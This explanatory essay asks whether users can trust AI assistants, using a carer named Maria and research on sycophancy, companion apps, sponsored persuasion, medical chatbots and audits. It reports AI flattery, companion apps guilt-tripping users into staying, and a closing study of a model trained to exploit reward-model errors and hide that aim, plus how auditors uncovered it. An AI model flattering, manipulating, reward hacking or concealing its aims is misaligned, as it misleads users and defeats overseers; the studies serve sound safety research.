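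Participants rated the affirming answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the affirming model's ability and integrity more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI thought less of it but were swayed just as much.

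Suppose Maria has quarrelled with her brother about who should pay for a carer, and asks the assistant whether she was unreasonable. It tells her that she was only standing up for herself, and she puts off ringing him for another month. She would probably rate that conversation with the assistant highly. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show whether the affirming model made people worse than they would have been alone or the disapproving one made them better. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The eleven models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so the experiments also don't show how today's models would score.

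Flattery also makes other messages more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), advisers argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions, and flattering the listener was the tactic most closely associated with success. If an assistant praised Maria's good sense, she might therefore be more likely to accept whatever it recommended next.

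OpenAI has described how flattery can get into a product without anyone intending it. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and endorsed worrying decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. The model did well in the company's standard tests and early users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

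OpenAI's own account is candid about a poor decision, and it agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found. If people prefer answers that mislead them, asking which answers they prefer will not reveal the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update because the flattery was crude enough for users to ridicule. A milder version might have passed every test the company was then using, and users would have been pleased with it.

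### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation and affection, and their makers earn more when users stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells from six popular apps. In more than a third, the app pressured the user to stay. It might remark that the user was leaving already, hint at something it had been about to show them, say that it would be lonely, or carry on as though they had not said goodbye. One app, built for mental wellness, did none of this, so companion apps can be built without this behaviour.

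The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. People sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative farewell as after an ordinary one. Some stayed because they were curious and others because they were annoyed and wanted to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. The more clingy or coercive messages also made people more likely to say they would give up the app.

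The study does not show that anyone at these companies deliberately made the apps use guilt. A model trained to keep conversations going could learn to do this without anyone intending it. The difference matters little to the user. If Maria's father used such an app in the evenings and it told him that it would be sad without him, he might sit up until one in the morning out of politeness. A general assistant has milder ways to prolong a conversation, and they can be hard to distinguish from help, because an offer to draft the email to the agency may be exactly what a tired person needs. OpenAI's advertising principles rule out optimising for engagement, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*, but users cannot check what the company's engineers measure.

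### Which practices could a provider admit to?

A labelled advertisement beneath an answer passes Baier's expressibility test fairly easily, because the provider relies on Maria accepting advertising in return for a cheap service, and she already knows that. Matching advertisements to her past chats is less certain to pass, because the provider then also relies on her talking freely. She might write less about her father's savings if she thought about her words being used to select an advertisement. OpenAI and Google both explain their matching publicly, but the practice fails the test if users keep talking freely only because few of them read the explanation.

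Sponsored persuasion relies on the user mistaking a sales pitch for advice. Salvi and colleagues came close to testing this. After participants had chosen their books, the researchers told them the purpose of the experiment and which books it had promoted, then again offered them a dollar to give up their book. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that a model had tried to persuade, and hardly at all in the search group. Some people minded being steered, but most did not mind enough to trade the book for a dollar. Like the servile wife who felt no resentment, they accepted the arrangement, and the experiment does not show whether they did so because it did them no harm or because they expected nothing better.

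When the assistant flatters Maria, the provider relies on her enjoying the agreement and mistaking it for an independent opinion. She might still enjoy it if she knew this, but she would stop thinking the opinion was independent if she learned that the assistant would have backed her brother just as warmly had he asked first. She could find that out by describing the quarrel again from his side. The guilty goodbyes fare worst when users understand them, since the people who saw what the app was doing grew angry and thought about leaving.

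Deployers' instructions cannot all be judged the same way. A recipe site that tells its assistant to discuss only cooking could publish that instruction without losing any users. But a care-comparison app would lose users if it revealed that it had told its assistant to put partner agencies first and not mention the partnership.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Requiring providers to disclose these practices would meet any objection to their secrecy, but research on human advisers shows that disclosure can go wrong. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain had people choose between two lotteries with the help of an adviser who recommended the worse one. When the adviser revealed that he would gain if they took his advice, they trusted the advice less but followed it more often. Refusing would have denied him his reward and implied that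 he was corrupt. People followed the advice less often when someone else told them about the conflict of interest, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

Disclosure can also affect the adviser. Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned.

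Users should feel less social pressure to follow an assistant's advice than a human adviser's, because an assistant cannot be embarrassed by a refusal and they can close the app and decide on their own. An experiment with e-books supports this. In one version, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. With the warning, 55.5 per cent chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2 per cent without it. The disclosure did not help much, but it did not backfire as it had with human advisers.

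The difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about twelve points. The researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so this comparison is a little less secure than those within a single experiment. Even with a twelve-point reduction, nearly half of the people who saw the labels would still have chosen a promoted book.

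The models also used the same tactics with the label as without it, and occasionally one presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw which books had sponsors without realising that the model was arguing for them. Consistent with this, when the researchers finally described the whole arrangement, people who had seen the labels all along gave up their books at the same increased rate as people who had seen none.

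A more useful disclosure would tell Maria what difference the money had made. Unlike a human adviser, software can answer the same question twice, with and without the sponsor's instructions, so a provider could note beside the agency's name that it would otherwise have ranked fifth. Neither set of experiments tried anything like this. A company would have little reason to do so unless the law required it, because the sponsor is paying for the difference that the notice would reveal.

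Flattery is even harder to disclose. A standing notice that the assistant may be too agreeable would apply to every conversation, so Maria could not learn from it whether she had been unfair to her brother.

### A duty of loyalty

Another remedy is to forbid the conflict rather than disclose it. The law does this with fiduciaries, who must act loyally for someone who depends on their judgement. Trustees are the standard example, and lawyers owe their clients similar duties. A fiduciary must use proper care and must not let her own interests compete with her client's or profit secretly from her position. If she takes a hidden commission, a court can make her hand it over even when the client has lost nothing.

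That last rule suits credence goods. If the care-comparison app took a secret payment from an agency, Maria would have to prove only the payment, not that another agency would have looked after her father better.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending fiduciary duties to technology companies. He compared their users to patients and clients, because people have to give online services a great deal of information about themselves and cannot see how it is used. The companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's. They could still make money, even from advertising, but they could not invite people's trust and then use what they had learned against them.

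Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, they wrote, directors cannot also be loyal to users without giving up that business. Doctors do not normally face this conflict, because their income does not depend on holding their patients' attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that a mild duty of loyalty would make such companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

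Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute gave users a right to loyalty, the company would have to respect it just as it respects employment law, and shareholders could not object. He meant the duty to add to competition law, not replace it. He seems to be right about the law. A pharmacy chain's shareholders, for example, cannot insist that its pharmacists dispense the most profitable drug. But Khan and Pozen's worry about incentives remains. A company that depends on advertising revenue will look for the weakest reading of loyalty that a court might accept, and it will usually know more than the court about how its product works.

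Their objection is strongest against an assistant funded by advertisers. A subscriber's money at least comes from the person the assistant is supposed to serve, although a provider can still flatter subscribers into renewing. The provider's corporate form also matters a little. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. That gives directors more room to put users first, but it gives users no right to sue if the directors don't.

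Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to assistants in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They want developers to design for loyalty by minimizing conflicts of interest and putting the user's interests first when conflicts remain. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman work through the steps this would take, beginning with identifying whom the system serves and finding out what is in those people's interests.

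Neither step is simple in Maria's case, because she asks on her father's behalf. An assistant loyal to Maria alone might help her choose the agency that saves her the most trouble. A lawyer in a similar position must establish who the client is. Loyalty also has to mean more than taking the client's side, because good lawyers regularly tell clients they are in the wrong. If lawmakers defined loyalty by users' satisfaction, they would end up requiring the flattery that Cheng and colleagues warn about.

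Legislators have so far preferred rules narrower than a duty of loyalty. Senator Brian Schatz has introduced a Data Care Act, which would impose such a duty on online services in the United States, several times since 2018, but it has not passed. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has similar requirements and also requires reminders to minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These rules might interrupt a companion's attempt to make a user feel guilty about leaving. Neither law requires a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own or covers paid placement in an answer about care agencies.

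For now, Maria can fall back on the law against deceiving consumers. If OpenAI took money to change ChatGPT's answers after promising not to, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the broken promise as a deceptive practice.

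## Can users learn from experience whether an assistant is competent?

Maria has used her assistant for three months and feels she has learned how good it is. Nearly all its answers have seemed sensible, and her father is well. But she couldn't tell at the time which answers about his tablets were right, and she still can't for most of them, because such advice is a credence good.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described Maria's difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree about a subject she knows too little to judge. Maria would be in this position if her assistant said that two tablets were safe together and her brother's assistant said they weren't. Goldman thought the novice could still use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, the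 interests that might bias them, and their track records. He was writing about people, and most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is a language model.

### Arguments and displays of confidence

Goldman doubted that novices can judge an expert's argument directly, because it usually rests on claims that only specialists can assess. If the assistant writes that the same liver enzyme breaks down both tablets, Maria can understand the sentence without knowing whether it is true or whether it matters. Goldman suggested that novices could judge indirectly, by watching how well each expert answers the other's objections. An expert who answers every objection while her rival struggles to respond probably knows more, though Goldman admitted that the expert might only be a better debater.

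A language model rarely struggles for words. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A listener can learn very little about who is right from skill in argument at this level.

Jones and colleagues measured how much being right helps an AI adviser persuade people. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

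Across the four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the true answer depended on how confident participants already were in their own answer. When they were about 50 per cent confident, AI advisers were almost as persuasive arguing for the false answer as for the true one, but when they were 90 per cent confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. So the arguments helped people to spot a falsehood mainly when they were already sure of the right answer, and people seldom consult an assistant about things they are sure of. Confidence was also a poor guide, as 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead about it, but those who liked thinking hard were somewhat harder to mislead.

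An accurate statement of confidence would help Maria more than a good argument. If the assistant were right nine times out of ten when it claimed to be 90 per cent sure, she would know which answers to check with the pharmacist. But the wording of an answer often reflects a house style more than how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

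In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions and gave some of them help from an AI search engine. People who saw it express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, although they still accepted some of its errors. Maria should therefore take an assistant's doubt seriously. She can infer much less when it expresses none, because it may sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right.

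Citations should be better evidence, because a user who cannot judge a claim can still open the source and see whether it supports the claim. But many users will not open it, and the source may not support the claim. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30 per cent of its individual statements. Newer models may cite more accurately.

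Training in the subject does not remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 doctors made decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. If doctors who assess skin conditions for a living can make this mistake, links beneath an answer about drug interactions should not reassure Maria until she has read at least one.

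In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant beside a post. For some users it only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of its output, which did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. People who found the assistant more humanlike tended to think it had their interests at heart, even after the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed, but they did not reliably think it more able. This last result is a correlation from one brief encounter, but it suggests that a friendly manner may mislead users about an assistant's good faith more than about its competence.

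### A second opinion from another model

Maria could ask a second assistant the same question. Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement counts only to the extent that the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

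Suppose Maria's assistant and her brother's each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medicines, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and both right on about 810. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is therefore 10 in 820, or about 1.2 per cent. But if half of each assistant's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 50 questions and both right on 850, so the chance is 50 in 900, or about 5.6 per cent. In that case, a second opinion that agrees with the first reduces the risk of error from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent, although Maria might have thought it almost eliminated the risk.

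Measurements suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If every question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, the figure would be a third. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Part of the overlap would probably appear among human experts too, because some questions are hard or badly worded.

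Disagreement between assistants is more useful to Maria than agreement. If two assistants contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and she has a reason to call the pharmacist. Disagreement would alert her to 90 of her own assistant's 100 mistakes if the assistants' errors were independent, but to only 50 if they shared half their errors. The pharmacist's opinion is more useful than another model's because she was trained differently and is likely to make different mistakes. Her opinion is less useful if the pharmacist consults the same assistant.

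### Exam results and real conversations

Credentials let a novice rely on the judgement of people who can assess an expert. Leading language models have impressive credentials, scoring well enough on medical knowledge tests to pass the American licensing exams. But a pass is better evidence of competence in a doctor, because she has normally also spent years learning to question patients. She would not be allowed to practise on the written exam alone.

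*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, provides the best evidence on how well a model's exam results predict its usefulness to the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that might arise at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to name medical conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

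Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

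Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, depending on the model. Users were then poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, compared with 38.7 per cent of the conditions that users finally listed. Two users explained their choices as though the model were a person, and one of them said it had seemed quite confident.

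Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces two conversations in which people described a headache that might have been caused by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o suggested to one person that it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room. The other person wrote that the pain came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency department. Neither user could have learned from one conversation that changing a few words would have changed the advice.

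Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. Language models acting as patients were also poor substitutes for the human participants, since they did better than the real people and varied less.

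*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and the tidy case in an exam question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, the referral letter and the history were enough for doctors to reach what became the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Maria may therefore need an assistant that asks good questions more than one that knows more pharmacology, and a licensing exam doesn't measure how well an assistant asks questions.

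The experiment has two important limits. Participants were imagining an illness, so they lacked the fear that might make a real patient careful and the symptoms a real patient could describe from experience. It also took place between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced its models several times. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better decisions by users.

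More recent evidence does not settle the question. WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026) reports on the health tool OpenAI began rolling out in July. The researcher Nick Tiller told the station that in one test, the tool recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for 52 per cent of genuine emergencies. His own study, published in April, found problems in a third to a half of chatbots' answers to health questions, but he conceded that the models it tested were already out of date. Neither figure measures what people did with the answers. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

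Other researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots built for particular medical jobs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one that they had designed with community members (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*). Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one that helps when patients move from a general doctor to a specialist (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Trials like these can show a clinic whether to adopt a particular system, but they are a less direct guide for Maria, who asks a general assistant questions at home and has to judge the answers herself.

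### Learning with and without feedback

Evidence about experts' interests helps a novice choose between them when one stands to gain from a wrong answer. This evidence is more useful for Maria's choice of agency than for her question about the tablets, where the larger danger is an honest mistake. For the tablets, she therefore has to rely on the track record.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layman cannot follow the calculations by which an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but he can see whether it happens when predicted. A long run of successful predictions gives him a good reason to believe the next one. This works because the layman eventually sees the answer. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people don't.

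In the first experiment, 123 American students each had five short conversations with an adviser run by GPT-4.5. For the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth, about a question they had felt very unsure of, the adviser always disagreed with them. It persuaded 95 per cent of students when it had always been right, 80 per cent when it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent when it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The three figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so the adviser's record made almost no difference.

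The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and gave some of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The adviser's last task was also harder than before, because it always had to argue for the wrong answer on the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who had conversations and saw the correct answers, a previously helpful adviser persuaded 67 per cent to change their minds, and a previously unhelpful one persuaded 21 per cent. Among those who had conversations but didn't see the correct answers, the helpful adviser persuaded 38 per cent and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. That last difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that these students had noticed which kind of adviser they had.

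The 67 per cent figure comes from students who had good evidence that their adviser was competent. Most of them followed it into an error they would otherwise have avoided. Relying on it was reasonable because it had answered four out of four questions correctly, but this reliance made them easier to mislead than the students whose adviser had always been wrong. When people's reliance on an adviser matches how often it is right, which is called calibration, they are protected over many questions but not on every one.

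In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using paid participants recruited online. Everyone saw the correct answers. Overall, participants agreed in the end with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83 per cent and the humans 50 per cent. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and the researchers had told them which answer to defend, so the result does not show that people would believe an assistant over an expert such as a pharmacist.

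Reliance on an assistant seems to start high and fall only when people see the assistant fail. Maria probably trusted her assistant in the first week and has seen nothing since to change her mind, though she may think that three months of good answers have earned her trust.

Even when users see an assistant fail, they may not rely on it less or understand why it failed. In the second experiment, students who never saw the correct answers still reported that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors than the others, but they did not rely on it any more than students with a worse adviser did. In the first experiment, most students followed the unhelpful adviser in the last conversation after seeing it fail four times, though they afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally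 likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. If Maria catches a mistake about an agency's prices, she too may be unable to tell whether the assistant was incompetent or had a reason to make that agency look cheap.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary use. The students discussed short puzzles for about a minute each, in a single session, and earned nothing for being right. The researchers had chosen puzzles that people find difficult. Maria has months to learn, and she cares far more about her father's tablets than the students had reason to care about the puzzles. On the other hand, the students with feedback saw the correct answer immediately and had no reason to doubt it, while Maria's feedback comes late, if at all, and also reflects causes other than the assistant's advice.

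### What fifty tasks can show

Even a careful, unbiased user may learn little from her own experience, because she may notice few of the assistant's errors. Suppose Maria's assistant makes an error in 10 per cent of the tasks she gives it, and she notices one error in five. She then notices an error in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, of tasks. After 50 tasks, the assistant will have made about five errors, and she should expect to have noticed one. The chance that she has noticed none, and so would think the assistant had never made a mistake, is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

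A clean record is only weak evidence that she has a good assistant. With a better assistant that errs in only 2 per cent of tasks, and with the same habits, she would have a 0.996⁵⁰, or 82 per cent, chance of noticing nothing wrong in 50 tasks. A clean record is therefore only 2.25 times as likely with the better assistant as with the worse one. If she had at first thought the two equally likely, she should now put the chance that she has the better one at about 69 per cent. If she caught every error, a clean record would be about 70 times as likely with the better assistant, and she could be nearly certain that she had it.

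It matters a great deal how many errors users catch, but users are poorly placed to know how many they miss. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how assistants ask clarifying questions, reports that 143 of its 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI. People may overstate how often they check, and someone who checks every answer can still miss an error that only a specialist would recognise.

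Suppose Maria does better than this and has a pharmacist verify all 50 answers. Even if every one is correct, the assistant's error rate may not be zero. An assistant with an error rate of *p* gets 50 tasks right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.058. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 50 correct answers therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 6 per cent. To rule out rates above 1 per cent, she would need about 300 verified answers without a mistake. An error rate of 6 per cent would be tolerable for recipes, but at that rate someone who asked about her father's medicines twice a week would receive about six wrong answers a year.

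### From tasks she can check to tasks she can't

These calculations assume that the next task resembles the ones before it. Most of the tasks Maria can check do not resemble the ones that worry her. She can tell whether a recipe worked, whether a telephone number was right and whether a letter to the council said what she meant, but not whether the advice about the tablets was sound. If the assistant did all 40 tasks of the first kind perfectly and got three of ten tasks of the second kind wrong, she would have seen no mistakes.

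Developers can correct a model most easily where they can check its answers, so training may improve it most on the kinds of tasks that users can also check. When people judge one another's competence, they rely on certain abilities tending to go together. An accountant who can explain a difficult tax rule can almost certainly add up a column of numbers. A language model may do the first and fail at the second, so users' instincts about which tasks are easy or hard for it can be wrong.

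In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how seeing a model answer one question changed people's expectations about another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people chose to give it, because its successes had led them to trust it with tasks it could not do.

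An assistant's performance can vary even within medicine. Deccan Herald's *AI Symptom Checker Risks* reports on a contest at Penn State University in which 34 students and staff submitted 212 health questions and the models' answers. Doctors judged 76.2 per cent of the answers accurate. The models did best on pregnancy and women's health and on ear, nose and throat problems, and worst on internal medicine, neurology and skin conditions. The contest used models as old as GPT-3.5 and gave prizes for the most accurate answers and for the most harmful one, so the overall figure is a poor estimate of the accuracy ordinary users get. But if these differences persist in newer models, Maria could get good advice about an earache and still know little about how well the assistant handles questions about her father's heart tablets.

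Maria can get better evidence by testing the assistant on questions close to the one that matters. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues appears to have deliberately withheld a symptom, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. Maria could similarly leave out her father's kidney disease and see whether the assistant asks about it. She could also ask the pharmacist to check ten of its past answers about his medicines. She would learn more about its advice on medicines from that than from 40 successful recipes. If all ten answers were right, she could rule out that the assistant is wrong about such things half the time, but not yet that it is wrong one time in four. If the company replaced the model the following week, some of what she had learned would no longer apply.

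## Who can check an assistant on the user's behalf?

Maria's pharmacist could check ten of the assistant's old answers. Professional testers could ask it ten thousand new questions and, if the company gave them access, read the assistant's instructions and training data. Patients routinely leave this kind of work to other people.

### How patients come to rely on strangers

Maria expects decent care from the doctor on duty at her father's hospital, though she has never met him. A licensing body checked his training before he could practise, and it can still strike him off. If he treats her father carelessly, a court can make him or the hospital pay, so both have a reason to be careful. Inspectors visit the hospital, read its records and talk to its patients. In England, Maria could look up some of the results in the General Medical Council's public register of doctors and the Care Quality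 Commission's published ratings of hospitals and home-care agencies.

These safeguards sometimes fail. Harold Shipman, a licensed family doctor in England, murdered more than 200 patients before anyone stopped him. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. People who rely on auditors to check accounts, or on the police to investigate crimes, still have to trust the auditors and the police.

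A general-purpose assistant does not need a licence to answer medical questions, and courts have only begun to decide when its provider is liable for a bad answer. Maria's confidence in the assistant would therefore have to rest mainly on inspection, and on whether she could use the inspectors' findings.

### Evidence that a layperson can use

O'Neill thinks people should aim to place their trust intelligently rather than simply trust more, which includes refusing trust to those who don't deserve it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she points out that investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much.

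An assistant's popularity doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide the fact. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, O'Neill mocks the kind of advertisement that claims 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. The millions of people who use an assistant can be wrong about it too.

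She says audits should give institutions a reason to behave well and help people who aren't experts decide whom to trust. Many audits don't help non-experts, even when they do give institutions that reason. Hospitals give patients long consent forms that few of them understand. A signature protects the hospital from liability, but the patient would have learned more from a short, honest account of the operation. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, and they tempt schools to choose easier exams. If a regulator ranked assistants by their scores on medical licensing exams, companies would train their models for the exams, even though Bean and colleagues found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with a model's help.

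O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source. Publishing everything would make this harder by giving them too many documents to go through. She wants institutions to account for themselves to independent people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it.

O'Neill also suspects that the growth of audit in Britain damaged public trust, since reported trust fell over the same years. That is weak evidence, and she doubts that such polls measure trust, but her point about usable evidence doesn't depend on this suspicion. Maria needs someone competent and independent to examine the assistant, and a finding she can understand and trace back to the examiner.

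### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues propose collecting evidence about the assistant's design, the company's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both.

At the design level, developers would test an assistant throughout development and keep monitoring it after release. According to the paper, most tests measure what a model can do and neglect what happens when people use it. For Maria's question about the tablets, developers could run a useful test by having carers ask the question in their own words and then checking what the carers gave their patients. But developers can't foresee every use of a general assistant, and large models sometimes behave in ways that nobody discovers until someone tries a new kind of question.

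Evidence about the company would include published principles, an internal review body, and a testing team that works independently of the people who build the model. Manzini and colleagues favour claims precise enough for somebody to prove them false. "No care agency has paid for a place in our answers" meets that standard, unlike "We care about carers". A company may keep information secret for good or bad reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Manzini and colleagues also note that a company can gain a good reputation at once by signing up to principles, and often suffers little if it later ignores them.

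Regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups provide outside evidence. They can check whether the company's own monitoring is sound and give users a way to complain and seek redress. Their work is harder because several firms may share responsibility for one answer. If a care-comparison app misleads Maria, its owner may have no access to the underlying model, and the model's developer may not have anticipated the app.

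Companies mostly write up their evidence for regulators and experts, so Manzini and colleagues add that somebody must also explain it to the public. This public explanation is O'Neill's second purpose, and it is easy to neglect because an audit can satisfy a regulator without it.

### What can experts find out about a model's aims?

An auditor looking for a secret payment can read contracts and bank records. An aim that a model has picked up in training is much harder to find, because there may be no written record of it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether experts could find such an aim.

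Marks and colleagues began by giving a model a hidden aim. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, one of which was to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model on fictional documents describing all 52, then on examples of answers that exploited most of them. The model also exploited some of the mistakes left out of those examples, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. It would add chocolate to a dish that didn't need it. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

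Four teams, who knew that the model had a hidden aim, then had three days to find out what it was. Three had the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, much as a paying business customer can. Only the first three teams found the aim. According to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*, the teams' methods included interpreting the model's internal activity, manipulating prompts and analysing the training data.

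The study involved only one model and four teams, so the fourth team may just have been unlucky. The successful teams also had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the reward model's faults in plain English. An aim that developed by accident would leave no such documents. However, the researchers later got the model to reveal its aim by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment had less effect. Outsiders who can only send messages may therefore discover more as their methods improve. AI systems can also do some of the searching, though in Anthropic's tests they exposed at most 42 per cent of the hidden behaviours, even when several worked together.

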